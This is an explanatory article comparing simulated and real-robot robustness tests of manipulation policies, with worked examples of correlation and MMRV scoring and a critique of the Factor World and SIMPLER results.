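# Do simulated and real-robot tests agree on which changes break a manipulation policy?

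## Sensitivity rankings and how their agreement is scored

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that takes camera images, and usually a written instruction such as "pick up the mug", and outputs movements for a robot's arm and gripper. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a function from observations to actions. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions.

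Manipulation policies often succeed in scenes that resemble their training data but fail after a change that a person would hardly notice, such as a moved lamp, a patterned tablecloth or a bumped camera. A robustness test measures how much harm each change does. The experimenter first runs the policy many times in an unaltered scene, called the base condition. Each attempt is a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. The experimenter then changes only one thing and runs the policy again. The kind of change, such as lighting, is a factor, and one specific setting of it, such as a particular dimmer lamp, is a perturbation. The success drop is the base success rate minus the success rate under the perturbation, so a policy that goes from 80% to 55% has a drop of 25 percentage points. The policy's sensitivity ranking lists the factors from largest to smallest drop.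 Developers can use it to see where extra training data would help most.

Yang and colleagues recommend testing five factors: where the objects stand, how many objects there are, surface textures, lighting and camera pose. On a physical robot that soon becomes expensive, because the number of rollouts is

factors × settings per factor × repeats per setting × policies.

Testing five factors at two settings each, with 20 repeats and two policies, takes 400 rollouts, plus 40 in the base condition. If each rollout takes two minutes, including the time a person needs to reset the scene, that is almost 15 hours of robot time for a single task. Nine tasks would take more than three working weeks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covered nine tabletop tasks with only 5 real rollouts per combination of policy, task and factor, compared with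 20 simulated ones. In total, it used 1,115 real rollouts and 11,800 simulated ones.

Simulation is appealing because a physics program with a renderer, which draws what the robot's cameras would see, can run the same test without anyone moving a lamp or clearing a table. Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) presents this control as a main attraction of its simulated scenes, since researchers can vary one factor at a time and hold the others fixed across thousands of them. But a sensitivity ranking from simulation is a guide to real robots only if the factors that do the most harm in simulation also do the most harm on the robot.

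### Policies, tasks or factors?

Papers on this subject usually report a "sim-to-real correlation", and the phrase covers at least three different findings.

*Policy agreement* means that several policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policy architectures on two tasks, both in a simulated reconstruction of the workspace and on the robot, and found the same order in each. Such agreement is common but not guaranteed. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) tested nine models in both domains and found only a weak positive correlation, with some models changing rank.

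*Task agreement* means that tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality. In *FabricBench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA π0.5 on six cloth-handling tasks and ran it 50 times per task in simulation and 20 times per task on a real two-armed robot. The difficulty rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). The benchmark also varies the fabric's colour and how crumpled it is at the start, but only in simulation.

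*Factor agreement* means that simulated and real-robot tests of the same policy rank the changes similarly. Of these findings, only this one directly concerns which changes break a policy, and neither of the other two implies it. The invented success rates below, in percent, show how much the three findings can differ.

| Condition | Policy A, simulated | Policy A, real | Policy B, simulated | Policy B, real |
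|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Lighting | 85 | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Distractors | 80 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Table texture | 75 | 80 | 35 | 40 |
| Camera pose | 70 | 85 | 30 | 45 |

Policy A beats policy B in every row, both in simulation and on the robot, so the policy rankings agree perfectly. The factor rankings, however, are reversed. From lighting down to camera pose, the drops are 5, 10, 15 and 20 points in simulation and 20, 15, 10 and 5 on the robot. A team relying on the simulated results would choose the better policy but spend its data-collection budget on camera pose, even though lighting causes the largest drop on the robot.

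Pooling makes this harder to spot. Across all eight perturbed cells (two policies times four factors), the correlation between simulated and real success is 0.86. Most readers would call that strong, but it is high because the 40-point gap between the policies is much larger than the differences among the factors. Several recent papers pool similarly. *WorldComposer* (2026) gives a single correlation of 0.91 over four policies, three tasks and several levels of generalization. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task, because four methods per task are too few for a stable correlation, and adds a separate ranking score for each task. Readers can't tell from either pooled figure whether simulated and real results agree on the effects of the factors alone.

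Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) report the best-known recent example of strong policy agreement in *MolmoSpaces*, the technical paper behind Ai2's platform. They ran several policies on a simulated "pick" task, which requires the robot to grasp a named object and lift it at least a centimetre, and compared the results with the same policies' scores on 752 pick tasks from RoboArena, a distributed programme of real-robot evaluation. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. The match is more impressive because the real trials did not copy the simulated scenes and the RoboArena scores give credit for partial success.

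Kim and colleagues also produced something close to a sensitivity ranking for π0.5. Covering the wrist camera cut its success rate to 2%, and covering the external camera cut it to 20%. Starting the arm away from its usual joint positions also lowered the success rate, while changing the light intensity made little difference. They ran all these tests in simulation, without matching tests on a real robot, so the 0.96 and the 0.98 don't show whether the factors would rank in the same order on a real robot, though they may well do so.

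*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* scored the two kinds of agreement separately for five VLAs in three simulators, and the simulators that ranked policies better also tended to reproduce the real pattern of vulnerabilities better. Three simulators are weak evidence for a general rule, and the same study contains a counterexample. After the team fine-tuned its policies on 20 simulated demonstrations per task, the policy ranking still matched reality reasonably well, but agreement on the factors fell below its level before any fine-tuning. The study's explanation is overfitting: a policy trained on one narrow simulated task may stop reacting to changes there, such as a reworded instruction, that would still hurt its performance elsewhere.

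Even agreement on how policies rank can depend on the type of change. In VLA-Arena, one of the three simulators, the five policies ranked in exactly the same order as in the real-robot tests when the wording changed (a rank correlation of 1.0), but the correlation was zero when the visual appearance changed.

### What counts as a drop

Comparing two sensitivity rankings requires first choosing how to measure the harm each change does to the policy, and different measures can rank the changes differently.

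The first choice is whether to rank changes by the signed drop in success rate or by the absolute change. Suppose a brighter lamp raises success from 60% to 70%, while a new tablecloth lowers it from 60% to 55%. The signed drops are −10 and 5 points, so the tablecloth ranks as more harmful. The absolute changes are 10 and 5 points, so the lamp ranks first. Averaging widens the difference between the measures. If one lamp setting helps by 10 points and another hurts by 10, the mean signed drop is zero and the mean absolute change is 10. Absolute change is a fair measure of how strongly a policy reacts to a factor, but the signed drop is the right measure of what breaks it. The sign matters even more when comparing simulation with the real robot. If a lamp helps by 10 points in simulation and hurts by 10 on the robot, the two results contradict each other, yet they count as perfect agreement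 when measured by absolute change.

"Absolute" can mean that the sign of a change is ignored, but Hu and colleagues use "absolute change" to mean a signed change in percentage points. They also report "normalized degradation", more often called the relative drop, which is the drop divided by the base success rate. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both 20 points, but the first is a relative drop of 25% and the second of 50%.

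For one policy on one task, this choice cannot change the order of the factors, since every drop is divided by the same base rate. It can when someone averages over tasks or policies with different base rates. The order changes this way in Hu and colleagues' simulated results for ACT, an imitation-learning policy. The base condition is a lightly folded cloth in its usual colours. One test starts with the cloth more heavily folded, and the other keeps the light fold but changes colours and textures.

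| ACT, simulated | Base | More folds | New appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten T-shirt, success | 70% | 16% | 28% |
| Flatten silk, success | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Mean drop in points | – | 29 | 24 |
| Mean relative drop | – | 58.6% | 60.0% |

The extra folds cause the larger drop in percentage points, but the new appearance causes a slightly larger relative drop. This reversal comes entirely from the silk task, where ACT succeeds in 5 of 50 base rollouts, so losing one more success raises the relative drop by 20 percentage points. The reversal disappears if one averages the success rates over the two tasks before computing the relative drops, which are then 72.5% for the folds and 60% for the appearance. A paper that reports relative drops therefore needs to state whether it averaged before or after computing them.

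Relative drops are also easy to misread. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) reports that success in a simulated picking task falls by more than 50% once five or more distractor objects surround the target. That drop is relative, and the best of the five generalist policies tested averages only 18% on the task, so the loss in percentage points is almost certainly much smaller than 50.

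Low success rates cause a further problem under either convention, because a success rate cannot drop below zero. Fast-WAM, another policy in Hu and colleagues' comparison, flattens silk 64% of the time in the base condition but never succeeds when the fabric changes colour or starts out badly crumpled. Both drops are 64 points, so we can't tell from the success rates which change is worse. If a policy already fails every base rollout, its drop is zero for every factor and its relative drop is undefined.

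*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* takes a different route and uses no base condition. For each policy it finds the factor with the highest success rate, S_max, and the factor with the lowest, S_min, and places every factor f between them:

sensitivity(f) = (S_max − S_f) / (S_max − S_min).

For each policy, the least harmful factor scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. These scores preserve the order of the factors but not the size of the harm. A policy with drops of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points gets the same profile as one with drops of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A reader also can't tell whether the factor that scored 0 hurt performance slightly, had no effect, or improved it.

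### Four scores on one example

Suppose someone has measured signed drops for one policy under five factors, in simulation and on a robot. The numbers are again invented. The last column is for the fourth score.

| Factor | Simulated drop (points) | Real drop (points) | Simulated rank | Real rank | Worst violation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | 50 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lighting | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
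| Distractors | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Table texture | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Object pose | 4 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

For factor i, xᵢ is the drop in simulation and yᵢ is the drop on the real robot. Their means over the n factors are x̄ and ȳ.

**Pearson r** measures how close the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ].

The coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. Here the numerator is 1,803.2 and the denominator is about 1,843.6, so r is 0.98, close to perfect agreement. But a single extreme factor can produce a high r, and camera pose contributes 1,458.6 of the 1,803.2. Without camera pose, the remaining four factors have r = −1, meaning that the more one of them hurts in simulation, the less it hurts on the robot.

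An extreme item can also lower the correlation, as happened in one comparison across tasks. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success for one policy on general manipulation tasks. Including three precision tasks lowered it to 0.74. On one of these, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation.

Pearson r also ignores any constant offset between the domains. In *DREAM* the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, although simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in every case but one. An offset that is the same in the base condition and under every perturbation doesn't affect factor rankings, because it cancels when the drop in success is calculated, but one that varies between factors may reorder them. To measure whether the simulated and real success rates themselves match, Yang and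 colleagues suggest the squared difference between them.

For a straight-line fit to one variable, **R²** is r squared. In the example it is 0.96. Squaring removes the sign, so the four factors without camera pose, whose order is exactly reversed, have an R² of 1.00, the same as four factors in perfect agreement. A factor comparison that reports R² therefore also needs to report the direction of the slope. Kim and colleagues give their result as R = 0.96 in one place and R² ≈ 0.92 in another, and a figure caption calls the R a "coefficient of determination", the usual name for R². The numbers are consistent, since 0.96 squared is about 0.92, but a reader who compares one paper's r with another's R² will think the second agreement is weaker than it is.

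**Spearman ρ** is Pearson r computed on the ranks instead of the drops. If no two factors tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between factor i's two ranks. The differences in the table are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3 (ignoring signs, which the squaring removes), their squares add up to 20, and ρ is 1 − 120/120 = 0. So the data that gave a Pearson correlation of 0.98 give a rank correlation of nothing at all. The camera drop of 60 points no longer dominates, because in ranks it is only one place above the next factor.

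However, Spearman ρ treats trivial and serious swaps alike. For example, two other hypothetical simulators could be scored against the real drops in the table. The first ranks every factor correctly except that it swaps lighting and distractors, whose real drops are 4 and 6 points. The second swaps only object pose and camera pose, whose real drops are 10 and 60 points. Both get ρ = 0.9 because each has one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. The first mistake hardly matters, and a rerun of the real test might well erase it. The second is serious because it ranks object pose above camera pose, the one change that ruins the policy.

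**Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV)**, which Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced to compare policies, weights each mistake by its real-world size. For any two factors, the violation is

V(i, j) = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if simulation and reality order i and j differently, and 0 otherwise.

For each factor one takes the largest violation it is involved in, and then averages over the factors:

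MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

Zero is the best score. In the example, lighting is out of order with distractors, table texture and object pose. Its largest real gap is with object pose, so its worst violation is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The last column of the table lists each factor's worst violation, and these average 4 points, an MMRV of 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale usual in papers. For the two imaginary simulators that Spearman ρ could not separate, MMRV is 0.008 for the harmless swap and 0.20 for the serious one.

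The same five pairs of numbers therefore yield scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0 and 0.04. Three of these suggest excellent agreement and one suggests very poor agreement, though all four are calculated correctly. This simulator is fine for finding the single worst factor, but it is misleading for deciding what to fix second, because it ranks last the factor that should come next.

A weakness of MMRV is that its scale depends on how far apart the real drops are. Suppose a policy's real drops are 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and the simulator ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The MMRV is 0.025, lower than in the example above, even though every pair is in the wrong order. With real drops of 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, the same reversal gives 0.25. An MMRV from a study of a policy that loses little under any change is therefore not comparable with one from a study of a policy that loses a lot. One remedy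 is to also report the MMRV of a fully reversed ranking, which is the worst value possible for those real drops. For the five-factor example that is about 0.54, so 0.04 is a good score. For the policy with drops of 1 to 4 points it is 0.025, so the simulator's score is the worst possible.

The published formula uses strict inequalities, so when two factors have the same simulated drop but different real drops, it counts a violation for the factor with the smaller real drop but not for the other. Such ties are common with 5 or 10 rollouts per setting because only a few success rates are possible.

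## Factor World and SIMPLER: five changes, two versions of one policy

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed the scene around a real robot one factor at a time and compared the results with those from Factor World, a simulated suite they built. A year later, Li and colleagues used the real-robot results from that study to check SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for policies trained on real data. Both papers report that simulated and real-robot tests agree on which changes do the most harm. Their numbers support this for the two most harmful changes, camera pose and table texture, but only weakly for the other three.

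### The real-robot tests

The robot had a mobile base, a seven-jointed arm, a two-fingered gripper and cameras in its head. It stood at a cabinet top in front of an acrylic wall and had to pick up whichever of six objects the instruction named. Its policy, RT-1, is a transformer network that takes the six latest camera images and the instruction as input. Xie and colleagues trained it on more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, all recorded with the robot's head at the same angle. For their main results they also used image augmentation, randomly cropping the training images and randomly changing their brightness, colour and contrast so that the policy depends less on exact appearance.

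They changed the lighting with bright LED lamps and coloured filters, and swapped the distractor objects for new ones. They put patterned paper on the wall to create new backgrounds, and the same paper on the cabinet top to create new table textures. They turned the robot's head to change the camera pose. They ran 12 rollouts in each setting, two for each object.

| Condition | Settings | Rollouts | Success | Drop (points) |
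|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 91.7% | – |
| Background | 3 | 36 | 88.9% | 2.8 |
| Lighting | 2 | 24 | 83.3% | 8.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 36 | 80.6% | 11.1 |
| Table texture | 3 | 36 | 52.8% | 38.9 |
| Camera pose | 2 | 24 | 45.8% | 45.8 |

The most informative comparison is between background and table texture, because both changes used the same paper. The policy lost about 3 points when the paper was on the wall and 39 when it was under the objects.

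Parts of this ranking depend on one or two rollouts. One more success among the 36 distractor rollouts would tie distractors with lighting, and two more among the 24 camera rollouts would move camera pose below table texture. The gap separating camera pose and table texture from the other three factors is much more robust, since the policy would have needed ten more successes with new table textures to match its success rate with new distractors.

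Xie and colleagues also changed two factors at once. Success was 52.8% with a new table texture alone, 50.0% with new distractors added, and 55.6% with a new background added instead. Results were similar in the simulated suite, where success under both changes was within 6% of success under the more harmful one alone for 16 of 21 pairs of factors. This suggests that testing factors one at a time misses little, at least for changes of this kind. The full set of real tests, over all policies and scenes, took 1,440 rollouts.

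### A simulated suite with other tasks and another policy

Factor World adds 11 adjustable factors to 19 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The factors include the five from the real tests, plus others that are awkward to change in a laboratory, such as the table's height and position. To compare simulation with the real robot, Xie and colleagues used three of the tasks and seven of the factors.

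The two halves of the study have little in common besides the names of the factors.

| | Real robot | Factor World |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick up the named object | Move a block to a goal, move a block between bins, open a door |
| What the policy controls | Arm, gripper and mobile base | Gripper position and grip |
| Policy | RT-1, with an instruction and 300 × 300 images | Small convolutional network with 84 × 84 images |
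| Training data | Over 115,000 human demonstrations | 1,000 or 2,000 scripted demonstrations per task |
| Camera change | Turn the robot's head | Vary the camera's position and angle at random, within 2.5 cm along each axis |
| Test settings per factor | 2 or 3 | 100 |

The abstract describes an ordering of the factors "that is consistent across simulation and our real robot setup". The claim in the results section is narrower. Table texture and camera pose were harder than background, lighting and distractors both in simulation and on the real robot. But the background was harder than lighting and distractors in Factor World, and the easiest of the five factors on the robot.

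That description limits the rank correlation (Spearman ρ) to between 0.5 and 0.7. If the simulated order matches the real one except that background moves up from last place to third, ρ is 0.7. If the simulation also reverses the top two factors and the remaining two, ρ falls to 0.5. The simulated and real tests therefore agree on how the factors divide into two groups, but clearly disagree at least once on the order within a group.

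Xie and colleagues suggest that background did little harm on the robot because the real training data contained many backgrounds. Only about 35% of the demonstrations came from the setting used in the tests, and the rest, which included tasks such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser, had other backgrounds. This explanation is plausible. If a factor's rank depends on the policy's training data, two policies trained on different data can have different rankings even if the simulator is perfect. A mismatch between the simulated and real rankings would then be no evidence against the simulator, and a match would be only weak evidence for it.

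The rankings also depend on how large a change the experimenter makes. In Factor World, the loss from a new camera or table position roughly doubled as the range of positions widened from 2.5 to 7.5 cm in each direction. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest loss for any factor from 40 points to under 10. So a claim that camera pose is the hardest factor applies to a particular amount of camera movement and a particular training set. Turning a robot's head and shifting a simulated camera by a couple of centimetres are not obviously changes of equal strength.

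### Running real policies in simulation

SIMPLER removes one of these differences. It takes policies trained on real data and runs them, without retraining, in simulated copies of the real scenes where researchers had tested them. Li and colleagues aim for a simulation just realistic enough that better policies score higher in it, not an exact replica. They concentrate on making the simulated arm move like the real one and making the images similar enough to real ones that the policy responds to them in the same way.

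For the movement they use *system identification*, which means tuning the simulator's parameters until it reproduces recorded behaviour. They take real demonstrations, replay the recorded commands in simulation without any correction along the way, and measure how far the simulated gripper strays from the recorded path:

L = (1/T) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖ + (1/T) Σ arcsin( ‖Rᵢ − Rᵢ′‖ / 2√2 ).

Here T is the number of time steps, xᵢ and Rᵢ are the real gripper's position and orientation at step i, and the primed symbols are the simulated ones. The first term is the average position error. The second is half the angle between the two orientations, averaged over the steps. A search procedure called simulated annealing then looks for the joint stiffness and damping that make L smallest, in three rounds over a narrowing range. With the real controller's stiffness and damping, the simulated gripper missed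 the Coke can that the real one had picked up. After tuning, it grasped the can.

The tuning also brought the simulated ranking of policies on the can-picking task closer to the real one. With the tuned values, the tracking error was 0.131 and the MMRV (0 is best) was 0.031. Two worse settings, with errors of 0.267 and 0.432, had MMRVs of 0.070 and 0.100.

For the images, Li and colleagues start from a frame of real video, erase the robot and the movable objects, and use what is left as the background of the simulated picture. A mask M equals 1 wherever the simulator shows the robot or an object that can move, and 0 elsewhere, so each pixel of the final image is

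M × simulated pixel + (1 − M) × real pixel.

SIMPLER calls this green-screening. The simulated objects and arm still look slightly wrong, so SIMPLER also matches their textures. It lines up a simulated object with its photograph and projects the photographed surface onto it. It recolours the arm using values from real video. Because the real arm's apparent colour shifts as it moves, SIMPLER tests each policy with four versions of the arm and averages the results. Green-screening and texture matching together are called visual matching.

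Green-screening uses a single photograph as the background, so it works only with a fixed camera. Tests of camera pose therefore need a scene that the simulator renders in full. Green-screening also doesn't capture the shadows that objects cast.

### Why partial matching did not help

Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, using several combinations of these visual steps. The success gap in the last column is the average difference between simulated and real success.

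| Real background | Drawer texture matched | Arm texture matched | MMRV | Success gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.087 | 27.2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.087 | 26.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.087 | 27.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 32.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.087 | 19.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.142 | 25.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.050 | 13.6 |

No partial combination ranked the policies more accurately than matching nothing, and a real background with a matched drawer but an unmatched arm ranked them less accurately. The real background alone brought the simulated success rates closer to the real ones, though. Li and colleagues suspect that policies react badly to scenes whose parts don't look like they belong together.

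The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Nearly all the ranking errors come from closing drawers, where RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on data from many kinds of robot, did worst on the real robot but best in simulation under every partial combination. With full matching it dropped to second in simulation, which accounts for the whole improvement from 0.087 to 0.050.

If the suspicion is right, though, it is a problem for simulated robustness tests in general, because they change one part of the picture and leave the rest alone. A new simulated tablecloth in a carefully matched scene may hurt a policy partly because it is new and partly because, unlike a real one, it clashes with the photographed surroundings.

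The physics seems to matter less, at least for rigid objects. Varying the can's mass and the gripper's friction changed success rates by up to 15% but left the policies ranked in much the same order. A second physics simulator gave similar correlations.

Visual matching gave a mean Pearson r of 0.924 and a mean MMRV of 0.056 across six policies, averaged over picking up a can, moving one object near another and using drawers. The paper's detailed results give slightly worse drawer scores than its summary, which would change the means to 0.915 and 0.066. Both pairs of means show strong policy agreement. Variant aggregation, an alternative that skips the matching and averages over many different-looking rendered scenes, gave 0.778 and 0.143.

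### Scoring the five changes

Li and colleagues then tested whether SIMPLER also shows which changes break a given policy. They ran two versions of RT-1, one trained with image augmentation and one without, on the two tabletop tasks, "Pick Coke Can" and "Move Near". They used the same five factors as Xie and colleagues, with two settings for most of them. The table gives their reported changes in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the two tasks.

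| Factor | No augmentation, simulated | No augmentation, real | Augmentation, simulated | Augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

On these figures, the simulated and real-robot tests agree closely. Without augmentation, they rank the five changes identically, so Spearman ρ is 1.0. With augmentation, ρ is about 0.87, because lighting and distractors swap places and background and table texture tie on the real robot. The Pearson correlations are 0.83 without augmentation and 0.97 with it.

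Camera pose is far from the other factors in three of the four columns, so it could account for much of the Pearson correlation. Removing it raises the correlation for the unaugmented policy from 0.83 to 0.99. The straight-line fit had been poor because table texture hurt that policy far more on the robot than in simulation, while camera pose hurt it about equally in both. For the augmented policy, removing camera pose lowers the correlation from 0.97 to 0.82. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on camera pose alone, although the four remaining points are very few for any correlation.

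The simulation predicts the difference between the two policies less accurately. Augmentation made the largest real difference with a new table texture, where it cut the reported loss from 38.9 to 16.7 points on the robot, but in simulation the loss rose from 14.4 to 18.9. Li and colleagues write that SIMPLER captures the effect of training with augmentation. That holds for camera pose, where the loss fell by about 8 points in both domains, but not for table texture.

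### Changes that helped, counted as harm

The published success rates for each setting allow a closer check of the simulated columns. Li and colleagues define the effect of a factor with a signed formula:

Δ = ½ Σ (success under setting k − success in the base condition), for k = 1, 2.

Δ is positive when a change helps and negative when it hurts. However, the numbers in the table match the mean *absolute* change, as the column heading indicates. A bar chart of the same numbers puts a minus sign before each one, so every change looks like a loss.

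Many of the simulated settings raised the success rate. In "Move Near", the unaugmented policy succeeded 46.7% of the time in the base scene, but 53.3% and 56.7% with new backgrounds and 48.3% and 60.0% with new lighting. A plain new table colour raised success too. Six of the nine "Move Near" settings also helped the augmented policy. Here are the simulated results again as signed drops, where a negative number means the policy did better.

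| Factor | No augmentation, as published | No augmentation, signed drop | Augmentation, as published | Augmentation, signed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | −4.2 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | −5.7 | 7.5 | −4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | −5.2 | 5.9 | −3.2 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

For the unaugmented policy, three of the five changes raised average success in simulation, but all five lowered it on the real robot.

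| Comparison with the real column | Pearson r | Pearson r without camera pose | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, as published | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No augmentation, signed | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Augmentation, as published | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Augmentation, signed | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

When the simulation results are also signed, rank agreement between simulation and robot falls from perfect to moderate for the unaugmented policy and rises to nearly perfect for the augmented one. The published comparison uses absolute changes in simulation but signed drops on the robot, so only the signed version compares the same measure in both, at least for the unaugmented policy.

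The base scene is probably part of the reason a new background or lamp helped. For the robustness tests, Li and colleagues used the fully rendered scenes from variant aggregation, not the visually matched ones. The rendered base scene is itself unfamiliar to a policy trained on real images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be easier than the altered scenes. The headline correlation of 0.924 comes from visual matching, so it doesn't apply to these tests. Variant aggregation did rank policies well on these two tasks, with correlations of 0.960 and 0.887, and its poor average comes mainly from the drawers.

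The distractor comparison mixes removing objects with adding them. The base scene for "Move Near" already contains a distractor, so Li and colleagues created the simulated variation by taking distractors away, whereas Xie and colleagues added new ones in the real tests. Success in simulation rose by 13.3 points for the unaugmented policy and 8.4 for the augmented one. Because the measure is absolute, both gains count as sensitivity to distractors. In "Pick Coke Can", where the simulated change adds objects, the absolute effect was only about 3 points for either policy.

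The MMRV values also need correcting. For the augmented policy, the table gives 0.041 and the bar chart gives 0.016, from the same data. Simulation misorders only lighting and distractors, whose real drops differ by 4.1 points. That gap is the worst violation for both factors, and the other three have none, so the mean is (0.041 + 0.041)/5 = 0.016. The chart is right, and the table gives the largest violation instead of the mean, as it does for every other nonzero MMRV. One of the table's zeros is also wrong, because simulation again misorders lighting and distractors for the unaugmented policy in "Pick Coke Can", which gives an MMRV of about 0.011. These errors are small and don't affect the overall findings, but anyone comparing a new simulator with SIMPLER's published MMRVs should recompute them first.

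### Whose real-world results?

Li and colleagues took the results in the real columns from Xie and colleagues instead of running new robot trials. Xie and colleagues tested only picking, with six objects, and had no counterpart to "Move Near". The comparison is closer than Factor World's because the policies are similar and the factors are the same, but it is still not a matched test. The lamps, papers and camera angles differ, and so does half of the task set.

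The two papers also label the same results differently. The real-robot column for the policy without augmentation reads 2.8, 8.3, 11.1, 38.9 and 45.8. These are exactly the drops in Xie and colleagues' main results, but they say that policy was trained with both kinds of augmentation. One of the papers must have mislabelled it, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. One reason to favour the later paper's labels is that the other column has smaller losses for camera pose and table texture, the two factors for which Xie and colleagues found that random crops helped most.

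The published scores depend a good deal on the column labels. If the two real columns have been swapped, matching each simulated column with the correct real one gives Spearman correlations of about 0.56 and 0.60 instead of 1.0 and 0.87. With signed drops, the swap matters less and only exchanges the two policies' correlations, 0.70 and 0.97, because both policies have the same simulated ranking: camera pose, table texture, background, distractors, lighting. But that shared ranking offers no evidence that simulated tests can reveal how one policy's weaknesses differ from another's.

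In simulation, camera pose ranks first and table texture second for both policies, however the change is measured. On the robot, camera pose also ranks first in both columns, and table texture ranks second or ties for second. A random ordering of five factors would put these two on top in the right order one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The order of the other three factors depends on measurement choices that a reader of the bar chart would not notice.

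Li and colleagues also compared settings within a factor. They report that plain new table colours lowered the two policies' success by 4% on average in real tests and 2% in simulation, while patterned ones lowered it by 25% and 24%. The simulated success rates roughly match these figures, with drops of about 1 and 25 points, but the real ones do not. In the table above, the real drops for table texture average 27.8 points over the two policies. Any average of 4 and 25 must fall between them, so the reported figures and the table can't describe the same set of rollouts. The finding that patterned colours do more harm than plain ones is still believable, and it means that "table texture" covers changes of very different severity.

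### Wrapping the robot's arm in paper

Li and colleagues tested whether the simulator could predict a real result in advance. While tuning the colours of the simulated arm, they noticed that Octo-Base, an open-source policy trained on data from many robots, was very sensitive to them. Its success rate in picking up the can ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colours. RT-1-X varied less, from 50.7% to 65.3%. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and tested both policies again.

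| Policy | Simulated range | Real, usual arm | Real, wrapped arm | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-Base | 0–29.3% | 29.3% | 0% | 29.3 | 100% |
| RT-1-X | 50.7–65.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 24.0 | 32% |

As predicted, Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's. Octo-Base lost all of its original success rate and RT-1-X lost a third, but in percentage points the drops differ by only 5.3, which is four rollouts out of the 75 in the standard real test of this task. The simulation had suggested a wider difference in points, with a range twice as large for Octo-Base as for RT-1-X.

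The drop in points may understate Octo-Base's weakness, because the policy started at 29.3% and couldn't have lost more than it did. The relative drop may overstate it, because a small added difficulty can make a policy that barely works fail completely. Octo-Base is more sensitive on both measures, but *much* more sensitive only on the relative one.

The test compared two policies under one change, so a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the right one. It doesn't show whether the arm's appearance matters more or less than, say, a new tablecloth. Still, the simulation drew attention to a factor that was not among the original five, and that factor then hurt performance on the real robot. RT-1-X lost 24 points, more than the augmented RT-1 lost to any change except camera pose. Finding changes worth testing on the robot may be a more realistic use for a simulator like this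 than ranking them precisely.

When Li and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in 2025, the abstract still said that SIMPLER reflects individual policies' sensitivity to such changes. RT-1 dates from 2022 and Octo from 2023, and both have since been superseded. Later robustness tests use stronger VLAs. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) applied 15 perturbations to three of them. The strong agreement on policy performance for the older generation may not carry over to newer policies either. In a 2026 conference paper, Jain, Zhang and colleagues found that simulation results still correlated poorly with the real-world performance of state-of-the-art generalist policies.

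## THE COLOSSEUM: fourteen factors and a printed R² of 0.614

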